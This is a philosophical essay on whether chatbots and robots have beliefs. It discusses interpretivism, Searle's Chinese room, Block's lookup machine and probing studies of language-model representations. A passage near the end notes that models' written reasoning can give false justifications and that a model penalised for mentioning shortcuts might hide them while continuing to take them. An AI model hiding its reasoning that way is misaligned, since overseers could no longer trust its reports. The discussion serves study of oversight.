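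Their disagreement appears when somebody draws a conclusion about minds. Suppose the man at the desk argues that the chatbot believes something, that whatever believes something has a mind, and that the chatbot therefore has a mind. The denier rejects the first premise. The agnostic accepts it only in the form "the chatbot quasi-believes something", so "believes" changes meaning between the premises, as "bank" does in Geach's example. To repair the argument, the man would need the premise that whatever quasi-believes something has a mind, which the agnostic has no reason to grant. The fictionalist accepts the argument inside the game, where the chatbot does have a mind, but she can't conclude from this that it has one outside the game.

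She therefore needs to know which conclusions still hold outside the game. "The page is out of date" is one of them, because it depends on text that the system produced. Others depend on nothing real, such as those about what a chatbot does between conversations. Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that people who make believe with artificial companions also imagine what the companions do when no one is looking. In the game, the chatbot may have spent the afternoon worrying about the man's mother. An agnostic could not say even that it "quasi-worried", because there was no behaviour that afternoon to interpret.

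Plain denial can extend to meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that text has a literal meaning only if it is produced with certain kinds of intention, which language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, then, surprisingly, the words on the screen were not false, because they did not state anything. The man came at the wrong time because he treated them as a statement, much as he might have relied on a stopped clock. He might accept this, since we do say that a stopped clock is wrong, but he will probably still think that the chatbot told him something.

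*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) comes close to saying that no reservation is needed. It argues that our everyday practice of crediting language models with knowledge, beliefs and desires gives us a defeasible basis for thinking that they have them. It holds that we can understand these states without heavy metaphysical assumptions. The receptionist would be entitled to mean her sentence literally until someone gave her a reason to withdraw it. The paper recommends much more caution about consciousness. People who think that belief itself is metaphysically demanding will not accept this division between belief and consciousness, and quasi-belief remains the safer term for them.

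### Whether speakers will remember the reservation

A reservation about whether machines really have beliefs protects a speaker from error only while she keeps it in mind, and Schwitzgebel doubts that people will. He says that an asterisk marking the new sense of a word is hard to pronounce, and that it is easier to stretch the old word until the new use no longer feels like a stretch. Someone might still ask whether robots *really* believe, but the question would come to seem like a philosopher's quibble.

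He has in mind a change in the language, in which "belief" would come to mean what "belief*" means now and people who cared about consciousness would use other words for it. Nobody would be making a mistake. Something like this has already happened to "memory", which we apply to computers without thinking that they reminisce.

But individuals may also forget the reservation even if the word's meaning doesn't change. A woman who says that her companion chatbot believes she is upset may go on to think that it is worried about her, and stay up late so that it isn't left alone. The second thought is much riskier than the first. Shevlin calls concepts like belief and desire "shallow", because they put few constraints on how a system works inside, and contrasts them with "deep" ones such as nausea, which we tie to particular bodily processes. A disembodied chatbot might satisfy a shallow concept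 without coming close to satisfying a deep one. So forgetting the reservation about "believes" matters less than going on to ascribe feelings to the chatbot.

Shevlin thinks that role play is psychologically unstable. A reader of a novel can easily keep some distance from the characters, but companion apps talk in the first person, use emotional language and build a relationship, often because their designers want to reduce that distance. The user has to keep suppressing her social reactions. Knowing how the system works may not be enough to keep that distance. Shanahan (2025) observes that as the models improve, even people familiar with their mechanics find it harder to resist the feeling of another mind.

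Mallory is more optimistic about users, and he defends the most famous one, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary. In the 1960s Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, let her try it in its role as a psychotherapist. She had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory asks what else she would have believed if she had been deluded. She would presumably have thought that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. A simpler explanation is that she was absorbed in a game about private matters and did not want a colleague to watch.

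Mallory admits that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there. But his method is sound, since a belief should show in more than one place. The same method leads to a different conclusion about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. Lemoine looked for a lawyer to represent the model's interests, which people don't do for a character in a play. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots, and denies only that this is typical.

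Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, holds that AI agents are accountable for their decisions only according to a fiction, and that the companies behind them should make it clear to users that the agent is a fictional individual. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss critics who fear that people will become emotionally dependent on chatbots that seem to care, or be exploited. A clear label might protect users who are confused about what they are talking to, but it would do less for someone like Weizenbaum's secretary, who, if Weizenbaum was right about her, already knew she was talking to a program.

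### What people think when they ascribe beliefs to machines

How often people forget that they have left open whether the beliefs are real is a question for psychologists. The classic evidence that people can talk of minds without believing in them is Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment. They showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door, and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and most of the others wrote about people. We can safely assume that the students did not think the triangles were alive, but the experiment did not test this, because it asked them to describe the film and not what they took to exist. It shows how readily people describe things as if they had minds, but not how well they keep up their reservation when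 a system answers back.

Even with a robot, the words alone don't show what a speaker thinks. An engineer who is sure that robots have no beliefs may say of one, "It believes that this is an apple", meaning only that its object-recognition module has output "apple". Someone who meant the sentence literally would use the same words. Datteri therefore thinks that researchers are too quick to infer what people believe from their words or from the boxes they tick. The same person may spontaneously describe a robot in mental terms but deny that it has a mind when asked to reflect.

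His argument is conceptual and isn't evidence of how common each kind of speaker is. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke write that they know of no evidence that people's opinions about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behaviour. If these opinions have no effect, the agnostic and the realist would predict equally well, which would fit Chalmers's view. But Datteri notes that the evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it.

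Datteri and Thellman have since worked together on the Swedish pilot study, but its "I don't know" answers are ambiguous by Datteri's standards. An agnostic in his sense has no belief either way, whereas someone may say "I don't know" out of caution while treating the robot in every other respect as a thing with a mind. Thellman and colleagues found that answers were stable within one questionnaire, which suggests that people did not answer on a whim, but not that they would give the same answers after a year of using a companion chatbot.

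Surveys about chatbots seem to find much more belief in machine minds. Shevlin reports two of them. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) gave people a short description of consciousness and asked how probable it was that ChatGPT had conscious experiences. About two thirds gave an answer above zero, and the researchers concluded that most people are willing to credit it with some form of experience. However, a sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a hundred would also give an answer above zero. The figure measures how many people do not rule the possibility out, and many philosophers would be among them.

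The other survey, which the Collective Intelligence Project published in 2025, had more than 3,000 participants in seventy countries. About a third said that they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. This is closer to what we would expect if the objection were right, because these people report a belief of their own and not just a willingness to entertain one. But "at some point" covers fleeting impressions and suspicions since abandoned as well as settled convictions. We also can't compare the figure directly with the much lower one for today's robots in the Swedish pilot, which concerned thoughts and intentions, not consciousness. A person can think that a chatbot has beliefs but no experiences.

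Answers also varied a good deal between cultures. Arabic-speaking participants were much more sceptical, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea. If they were mostly using the same few chatbots, product design can't fully explain how sceptical people are.

Participants' judgements seem to have depended less on the chatbot's expressions of sympathy than on changes in its tone over time and on its unprompted questions, which they took for real curiosity. A user can justifiably interpret such a question as expressing a quasi-desire to know more about her, but many participants evidently went further and concluded that something was conscious. A single survey can't establish whether they concluded this because they talked about what the chatbot "wants" and "thinks", or would have done so anyway. To find out, researchers would have to follow new users for some months and ask some of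 them to avoid such words.

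## The view that agency depends on inner states

According to the main rival of ascriptivism, beliefs and desires are inner states, and a movement is an action only if such states cause it in the right way. On this view, we can't say whether a chatbot acts at all until we have asked what goes on inside it, a question that someone who credits it with quasi-beliefs can put off. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a thing means guessing about its inside, and the guess may be false however well it fits the behaviour. Many philosophers accept at least part of this view. *AI Wellbeing* cites Schwitzgebel's judgement in 2011 that probably most philosophers of mind held some form of representationalism, the theory that believing something requires an inner representation of it with a suitable role in thought and action.

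### Acting for one reason rather than another

When Davidson wrote his 1963 essay, many of his contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" mentions a cause of his kneeling. They thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. If a driver raises his arm as he comes to a turning, we understand what he did once we learn that he was signalling, and we don't seem to need a cause as well.

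Davidson agreed that a reason gives us a new description of the action, but he thought that this account did not explain what it is to act because of a reason. Suppose the driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, but raises it to wave to a friend. He had a reason to raise his arm that was not the reason why he raised it. His situation, knowledge and movement may be the same as if he were signalling. Davidson proposed that the two cases differ in which reason caused the movement. He thought that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative, but he did not claim to have ruled out every one.

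He also pointed out that we can be wrong about our own reasons. Suppose you poison Charles, who is in great pain. You want to spare him the pain, but you also want him out of the way, and you may be mistaken about which desire made you do it. If you can be mistaken, there seems to be a fact about which desire it was.

Davidson's opponents objected that causes require laws, and that we have no law for predicting what people with a given reason will do. Davidson replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the event, but it need not mention rocks or windows. Similarly, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody looks for a law connecting events reported on those pages. The laws that cover our actions may likewise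 be physical or chemical ones that don't mention beliefs.

Given this reply, Davidson's view only partly supports those who hope to find beliefs by examining a machine's internal workings. He thought that there is an inner cause whenever someone acts for a reason, but that no strict law links physical descriptions of that cause to descriptions of it as a belief. To find out what someone believes, we still have to interpret them. He could therefore be an interpretivist about belief while insisting that reasons are causes.

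Interpretivists who want to avoid appealing to causes can ask, as McCarthy's approach allowed us to ask about the robot's detour, whether the agent would have done the same without the reason. This test fails when the agent had another reason that would have been enough. Larry went to the barber for a haircut, but if he hadn't needed one, he might have gone anyway for the cream soda. An interpreter can look more closely and see whether he heads for the chair or the fridge. But a poisoner with motives of both mercy and malice might have killed Charles in exactly the same manner from either motive alone. A causalist can say that only one of them caused the killing, whereas a strict interpretivist has to say that there is no fact about which one did.

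*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* offers a better reply for people who deny that reasons are causes. It argues that causalists can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by adding that this reason motivated them more strongly, and that their opponents can say the same. An interpretivist could take "more strongly" to mean that the person would give up more for one end than for the other, which other people can sometimes observe, although the phrase naturally sounds like a claim about causes.

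### Causing an action in the right way

Even a causalist has to admit that the right causes can produce the right movement without producing an action. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted to kill his enemy, believed that pulling the trigger would do it, and caused his death by pulling the trigger. But we would hesitate to say that he killed him intentionally.

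David Armstrong suggested that the chain of causes must roughly match the agent's plan. This may deal with the gunman, whose plan did not include the pigs. It does not deal with the climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by this wish that he lets go, because there the chain goes wrong before it leaves his body. Davidson considered adding that the climber's belief and desire must first cause a further desire, to loosen his hold. But then we would have to ask how they caused that desire and how it caused his fingers to open, since it too might merely have unnerved him. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for mental states to cause an action. He still believed that actions have mental causes, but no longer expected anyone to define action by means of them.

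The same thing could happen in a machine. Suppose the delivery robot stores "corridor blocked" and has the goal of reaching the laboratory. These set off so much calculation that its processor overheats, a motor cuts out, and the robot swerves into the courtyard. A technician who traced the swerve back to the stored belief and goal would have found the states that a causalist asks for, but the robot would still not have taken a detour. So finding belief-like states in a machine and showing that they affect its movements isn't enough to establish that it acts.

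An interpretivist can partly explain the difference without describing the mechanism. If someone had shut the courtyard gate, the overheated robot would have run into it, while a robot taking a detour would have looked for another way. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have shaken the rope free if it had caught on his glove. Harry Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action because the agent guides it as it happens, not because of its earlier causes. This explains why the climber's slip was not an action. Guidance often shows in how someone deals with obstacles.

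The unnerved climber may also be ready to deal with obstacles. Suppose he has decided to let go of the rope in a moment, and the thought upsets him so much that his hand opens early. If the rope had caught, he would have freed it. He was prepared to guide the movement but didn't guide this one, and it is hard to say what that means without mentioning what went on in him. The interpretivist may find a clue in his startled face. If there were no outward clue at all, she would have to deny that this movement differed from a guided one, and most of us think the climber would know of a difference.

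### Searle's two kinds of ascription

Searle thought that belief requires more than causes, and that when we ascribe beliefs to machines, we are usually not describing the machines at all. In 1980 he distinguished *intrinsic* intentionality (being about something, as a belief may be about a corridor) from ascriptions that are relative to an observer. "Carter believes he can win the election" ascribes an actual mental state to Jimmy Carter. "The word 'Carter' refers to the president" only means that people use the word to refer to him, and ascribes no mental state to the word. Searle later used the term "as-if intentionality" for remarks such as "my lawn is thirsty", since the lawn has no intentionality and only resembles something that is thirsty. On his view, the receptionist's remark about the robot's belief is like the one about the lawn.

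McCarthy credited thermostats with beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory denying this faces a counterexample. He said that real beliefs can be nervous or confident, dogmatic or superstitious, and asked his readers to think for a minute about what it would take for the piece of metal on the wall to have one. He added that if McCarthy were right, the project of explaining the mind by means of computers would fail, because it was supposed to tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and there would be little difference to find.

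McCarthy answers in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he never meant to credit all machinery with beliefs. He says we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when they best express what somebody knows about it. For example, it makes good sense to tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, since the child knows what fooling is and may know nothing about furnaces. Searle could accept this explanation of why the ascription is useful to the child and still deny that the thermostat has beliefs, because it is also useful to tell children that plants are thirsty.

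In his main argument, the Chinese room, Searle imagined that he was locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside passed in slips of Chinese writing, which he couldn't read, and the rules told him which strings of characters to hand back. If the rules were good enough, his answers would be as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he would not understand a word. A computer running the same program does nothing more than he does in the room, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

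Some of Searle's critics replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system is inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. McCarthy compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that the process does if it meets certain other conditions for understanding.

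Suppose a slip comes in that means "Your building is on fire." Searle stays in his chair and copies out a reply urging the writer to ring the fire brigade. An interpretivist can agree that Searle does not understand Chinese, since his conduct makes no sense as a response to the message. But the reply does make sense, so she has some reason to credit something with understanding, and Jekyll is the obvious candidate. Searle would say that the characters mean no more to Jekyll than to him. He and the interpretivist then disagree about whether understanding is anything beyond the pattern she has found, and the thought experiment does not settle that.

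Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of circumstances, and we knew nothing more about it, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to ascribe mental states to it. But he thought we would withdraw the ascription and regard the robot as an ingenious dummy if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. In Hart's terms, this makes the ascription defeasible.

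But a full explanation of how something works doesn't normally have this effect. If neuroscientists traced every nerve impulse involved in my walk round by the courtyard, nobody would conclude that I had no reason for taking it. Searle's answer is that brains have causal powers that produce intentionality, and that a program as such has none of these powers. He allowed that Martians made of different stuff might have them too, and compared this to the question whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But we can test for photosynthesis by looking for the sugar it produces, whereas the only product of intentionality we can test for from outside is behaviour, which Searle says is not enough. If he is right, we have a reason to doubt what the receptionist said, but no way to find out which machines her description would fit.

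### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a case in which it is much clearer what is wrong with the machine's inner workings. He considers the idea that being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, suggests this idea. Block supposes that the test lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. They might decide to make the machine answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

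When the judge types a sentence, the machine looks for the conversations on its list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge answers, it looks for the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine passes the test, and the programmers could prepare such a machine for a test of any fixed length. But Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any good joke it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

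The list would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so each particle would have to store about 10¹⁴²⁰ conversations. The programmers could save space by arranging the list as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's fifty sentences would then vary, giving (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. But a judge can also type grammatical nonsense, and if the machine must handle all 10³⁰ grammatical sentences, the total returns to 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

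An interpretivist may reply that the machine doesn't matter because it could never exist. Any real thing that kept up a sensible conversation for an hour would have to work in some cleverer way, so good behaviour remains excellent evidence of intelligence. Block can accept this, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. If the interpretivist amends her theory to exclude systems that rely on an explosively growing list, she adds a condition on the system's inner workings, which is what Block wanted.

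*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that his machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Its conversation is odd even if every line is sensible, because it may chat about the rain although no rain has ever affected what it says. Block had considered a related complaint, that the machine would know nothing of this week's news, and answered that the programmers could simulate a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. He also extended the example to a robot. If its sensors can register only finitely many readings in a given time, the programmers could list a suitable movement for every sequence of readings, and the robot would put up an umbrella when it rained.

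An interpretivist might also credit the programmers with the intelligence. Block compares his machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, and seems to be a genius until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. To explain Jones's good moves, we have to mention what the grandmasters wanted and believed. This explanation comes naturally to an interpretivist, but it appeals to the history of the moves and not to anything inside Jones. Block notes that it is logically possible for the machine's list to have arisen by accident, without any programmers. The interpretivist would then have to call the machine intelligent or agree with Block.

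Block holds only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour disqualifies a thing from being intelligent. If we met Martians who traded with us and enjoyed our films, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds were organised differently. An ascriptivist could therefore rule out machines that work from giant lists and keep the rest of her view, though she should be able to say why discovering such a list counts against a machine when so many other discoveries about its workings do not.

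McCarthy's conditions do not supply the reason. The state of the tree-searching machine is its place in the tree, which depends on everything said so far. We could write beside each place whatever Aunt Bertha would believe at that point in the conversation. These beliefs would change sensibly as messages came in, and the machine would assert what it believed. But no single part of the machine is her belief that the dustmen come on Tuesdays. If the programmers found that the dustmen come on Wednesdays, they would have to correct every branch on which the subject comes up, and any branch they missed would still give the day as Tuesday. In a person, or in a robot that steers by a map, a single change alters many responses at once. This is a good reason to care about inner states, and it suggests looking for single states that affect many responses.

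### Whether language models represent the world

Even a language model with a trillion (10¹²) stored numbers is far too small to hold Block's list, so language models must produce their answers in some way other than looking up whole conversations. We cannot tell from this alone whether they contain anything like a belief.

A language model converts each word of a text into a long list of numbers and revises these lists through many layers, so that the list for "cat" comes to reflect the words before it. From the final list it calculates how likely each possible next word is. The numbers it computes while processing a text are its activations. They differ from its weights, which are set in training and stay the same from one text to the next. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether activations can represent the world, that is, be true or false of it. They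 compare what is known about the models with the main theories of what makes something a representation.

Some of these theories, following Fred Dretske, require an inner state to carry information, as smoke carries information about fire. Fodor also required the state to help cause the system's behaviour and to take part in familiar kinds of reasoning. For example, a robot that represents the corridor as blocked and the courtyard as the only other route should tend to choose the courtyard. Structural theories require the relations among inner states to mirror the relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein point to studies of how models represent colours and directions. Other theories require a history of selection, like the one that produced animals' eyes. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training is such a history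 and that language models meet all these conditions. They leave aside theories that base representation on conscious experience.

Much of the evidence comes from *probes*, small separate programs that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, without access to the text that produced them. To find out whether a model registers truth, they might train a probe on the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled "true", and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled "false", and then test it on the activations for new statements. If the probe does well, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth.

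Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is an experiment, published in 2023, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on Othello, a board game where two players place black and white discs on sixty-four squares. The model saw only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", and nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to produce legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. The researchers trained probes to tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The developers supplied only the moves, so this case doesn't fit Longin's objection that artificial systems get their representations from their developers.

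A successful probe may still mislead us. If the activations recorded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the position itself, even though the model didn't represent the board. Researchers therefore edit the activations as well as reading them. In Goldstein and Levinstein's deliberately simplified example, one number is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. We change the 1 to −1 and see whether the model now chooses moves that would be legal if the square were white. If it does, the number was helping to guide its play. Goldstein and Levinstein report that models' outputs do depend on their activations in this way, which meets Fodor's demand for a cause and gives some reason to think that the representation the probe found belongs to the model.

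### What would make a representation a belief

A representation need not be a belief. I may represent the corridor as blocked because I am imagining it, or because I am afraid that it might be. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 for an inner state of a language model to count as a belief. Applied to the hospital chatbot, whose web page gives the wrong end of visiting hours, they are roughly these:

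- **Accuracy.** States of this kind should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. The chatbot can be wrong about visiting hours, since its page is out of date, but it should be right about a great many other things.
- **Coherence.** They should fit together. If the chatbot represents visiting as ending at eight, it should not also represent visitors as welcome at half past.
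- **Uniformity.** The same kind of state should turn up whatever the subject, so that the chatbot represents truths about parking in the same way as truths about wards.
- **Use.** The state should help to produce what the chatbot says.

Block's machine fails the condition of uniformity at least, because it has no state that recurs from one branch of its tree to another.

Researchers have looked for a "truth direction", a consistent way in which a model's activations differ between true and false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe in 2023 that seemed to detect one. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes of this kind, which had learned only from affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not". A simple calculation suggests how this can happen. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and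 −1 for a negative one. In the hospital, where visiting now ends at nine:

| Statement | *t* | *p* | *t* × *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting ends at nine. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visiting ends at eight. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Visiting does not end at nine. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Visiting does not end at eight. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

*t* and *t* × *p* are the same on the affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those statements could learn either. If it learns *t* × *p*, it will get every negative statement wrong. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later found that models have both a direction that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when the statement is negative.

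Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark report that sufficiently large models separate true statements from false ones quite cleanly, across different sets of statements, and that editing the activations can make a model treat a false statement as true. Friedman and Duede take results like these to support accuracy and uniformity. The evidence about use is less clear, and there is no consensus that language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein also find the evidence about use less clear. They are confident that the models have inner representations, but not that the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. So the rival view does not yet give a definite answer about language models, though the research has made some simple answers hard to defend, such as the claim that the models contain nothing but a record of words.

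### Identifying a belief by what it does

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes could settle the matter on their own. Researchers decide in advance what a probe should look for, and they may choose badly. In the Othello model, probes gave very different results when researchers asked whether a square was "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Labeling statements "true" or "false" has a similar weakness, because experts widely believe most of the true statements in a training set. A probe that seems to track truth may therefore be tracking expert opinion.

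Their main worry is about states that resemble beliefs. A barrister may act all day on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance. It guides what she says, has to be fairly consistent, and can concern any subject, so it seems to meet most of the conditions for belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, whereas what the barrister accepts depends on what is at stake. She would not rely on her client's innocence when deciding whether to lend the client money.

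To find out whether the hospital's chatbot believes that visiting ends at eight or only accepts it, we would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch how it responds. We might tell it that a man will miss his last chance to see his mother if that time is wrong. If it then suggests ringing the ward, perhaps it had only accepted the eight o'clock limit. A probe trained on true and false statements would not reveal this difference, and Friedman and Duede think that even designing data that would let a probe detect it is a research project in itself. They conclude that evidence about inner states must be combined with careful study of behaviour in many settings.

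An ascriptivist may argue that looking inside the chatbot is a roundabout way of ascribing beliefs from behaviour. The condition of use requires that a belief guide output, and we call an activation "the belief that visiting ends at eight" only because of how it responds to text and what it leads the chatbot to say. If it had the effects of a wish, we would call it a wish.

This does not follow. Doctors first identified measles by its rash, but the disease is a viral infection, which they can now detect before the rash appears. In the same way, researchers might learn from behaviour which inner states function as beliefs, and later use those states to correct a judgement based on what a system says. If a chatbot gave a visitor the answer eight while the state that normally guides its answers indicated nine, researchers would have reason to suspect that it was misleading him. The comparison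 assumes that beliefs share one kind of inner state, as cases of measles share one virus. If different models handle beliefs in quite different ways, believers may have only their behaviour in common.

Chalmers would use both behaviour and inner states as evidence. He draws on David Lewis's thought experiment about a man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl, including what goes on in his brain, and have to work out what he believes and wants. As The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains, Chalmers proposes to do the same for AI systems by interpreting their weights and activations together with their behaviour. He relies partly on what a state correlates with and partly on how the system uses it. An interpretivist can welcome this, since interpretation can draw on inner states too. But Chalmers also thinks that present methods give only a partial view. In 2024, researchers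 used one of them to find over 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If this feature is active, we know that the model is processing something about the bridge, but not whether it believes that the bridge is red or wants to mention it.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The Decoder notes that this text is often an unreliable guide to their inner states, and that models frequently give false justifications. Training could make it less reliable still. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many and stop mentioning them. Someone who took the reasoning for a record of the model's intentions would think in either case that the penalty had worked. But written reasoning is an output,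 like the model's answers, and it can change without a matching change in what the model does.

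## Whether beliefs can explain behaviour if we do not say they exist

Researchers who ascribe beliefs to AI systems often add a disclaimer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, ascribes beliefs to these systems without committing to their having a "mind" or "consciousness". Tollon goes further and is agnostic about whether the beliefs themselves exist. He also wants to use those beliefs to explain what machines do, and it is not obvious that he can do both.

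Suppose a visitor asks why the delivery robot went round by the courtyard, and the receptionist answers, "Because it believed that the corridor was blocked." The difficulty for an agnostic is this:

1. An explanation is good only if what it cites is so.
2. "Because it believed that the corridor was blocked" cites a belief.
3. Therefore, anyone who accepts this explanation accepts that the robot had the belief.

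The first premise fits the way we treat other explanations. If a courier says he is late because he had a puncture, but adds that he takes no position on whether he had one, he hasn't explained why he is late. Predictions don't have to meet this standard, since a sailor can rely on a tide table even if its author was wrong about the moon. An agnostic who only wanted to predict the robot's behaviour could therefore ignore the argument.

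Tollon can't ignore this question, because he faults behaviourism for leaving out the causes of behaviour. If a belief caused the detour, then the belief existed. If something else caused it, the receptionist's explanation doesn't mention the cause. Unless Tollon can say more, his agnosticism about whether beliefs exist also leaves out the causes of behaviour.

### What the receptionist is committed to

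The usual test of what a theory commits us to comes from Quine's *On What There Is* (1948). If we say that there are prime numbers between 1000 and 1010, we commit ourselves to numbers, and if we say that there are centaurs, to centaurs. But using a name need not commit us to anything. We can rephrase "Pegasus does not exist", roughly, as "Nothing is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured", which doesn't name the horse, so the sentence doesn't need a Pegasus to be about. Our commitments come from words such as "something" and "there is", which logicians write as ∃x, where x is a variable. As Quine put it in *Ontology and Ideology*, a theory is committed to exactly the things that its variables must range over for its statements to be true.

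Let B stand for "believes that the corridor is blocked" and r for the robot. The receptionist's claim about the robot is then

Br

From "The robot believes that the corridor is blocked", it follows that something, namely the robot, believes that the corridor is blocked (∃x Bx). It does not follow that there is a further thing, a belief, which the robot has. Quine made a similar point about colour. We can agree that there are red houses, roses and sunsets, and still deny that they have an additional thing, redness, in common.

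So the receptionist can avoid committing to beliefs as objects, as long as she can rephrase remarks like "One of its beliefs made it turn". This doesn't help the agnostic much, because Br still has to be true. That requires the robot to believe that the corridor is blocked, and the agnostic declines to say whether it does.

However, Quine's criterion only tells us what must exist if a theory is true. Quine sometimes used the slogan that to be is to be the value of a variable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ontological Commitment* warns that the slogan can mislead because it doesn't mention a theory. Somebody might use a theory without believing it, and so without believing in the things it requires.

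### Treating the explanation as evidence

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, accepts the commitment. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett sometimes defines an agent as whatever we can usefully predict from that stance, which makes agency seem to depend on the observer. List compares the stance's success to his driving licence, which is evidence that he can drive but isn't what makes him able to. We believe in gravity because it explains so well what physical things do. He thinks we can have the same kind of reason to believe that a machine is an agent, especially if we can't explain its behaviour in any other way.

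A critic may say that talking as if a robot had beliefs is useful, but that really there is only a mechanism. List replies, much as McCarthy did, that a low-level description of a machine's workings can be true without making a description of its beliefs false. A person is a biophysical system, but we still can't explain why she voted as she did without mentioning what she believes and wants.

List's test gives the receptionist little support in the case of the three-state delivery robot, because the robot's states and what triggers them explain everything it does. List likewise thinks we don't need to view thermostats and chess computers as agents that make choices. But suppose the hospital buys a robot that plans routes over eleven floors, asks porters to move their trolleys, and brings a parcel back if the laboratory is shut. Nobody could write out its states. If we can make sense of this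 robot only by saying what it believes and wants, List would count that as good evidence that it does believe and want things.

But we may need to talk about beliefs only because we don't know how a machine works. If the hospital lost the manual for the three-state robot, the receptionist might be able to explain its movements only by ascribing beliefs to it, but losing a manual can't be evidence that a machine has beliefs. List therefore needs cases in which a lower-level description would leave something out even if we had it.

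One can accept the commitment without being certain of it. In *The relevance of ontological commitments*, the physicist Echenique-Robba (2014) treats the existence of electrons as a working hypothesis, justified by the theory's success even if nobody ever proves it. The receptionist could treat the robot's belief the same way. If she is 70 per cent sure that her explanation is right, she should be at least 70 per cent sure that the robot has the belief, since the explanation can't be right otherwise. Some people who call themselves agnostics may want only this much caution.

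### Whether the belief made the difference

List's account of causes helps to show what a lower-level description might miss. According to List, a mental state is the cause that makes the difference to an action if two things are true:

1. If the person did not have that state, they would not perform the action.
2. If they had that state in other similar circumstances, they would also perform it.

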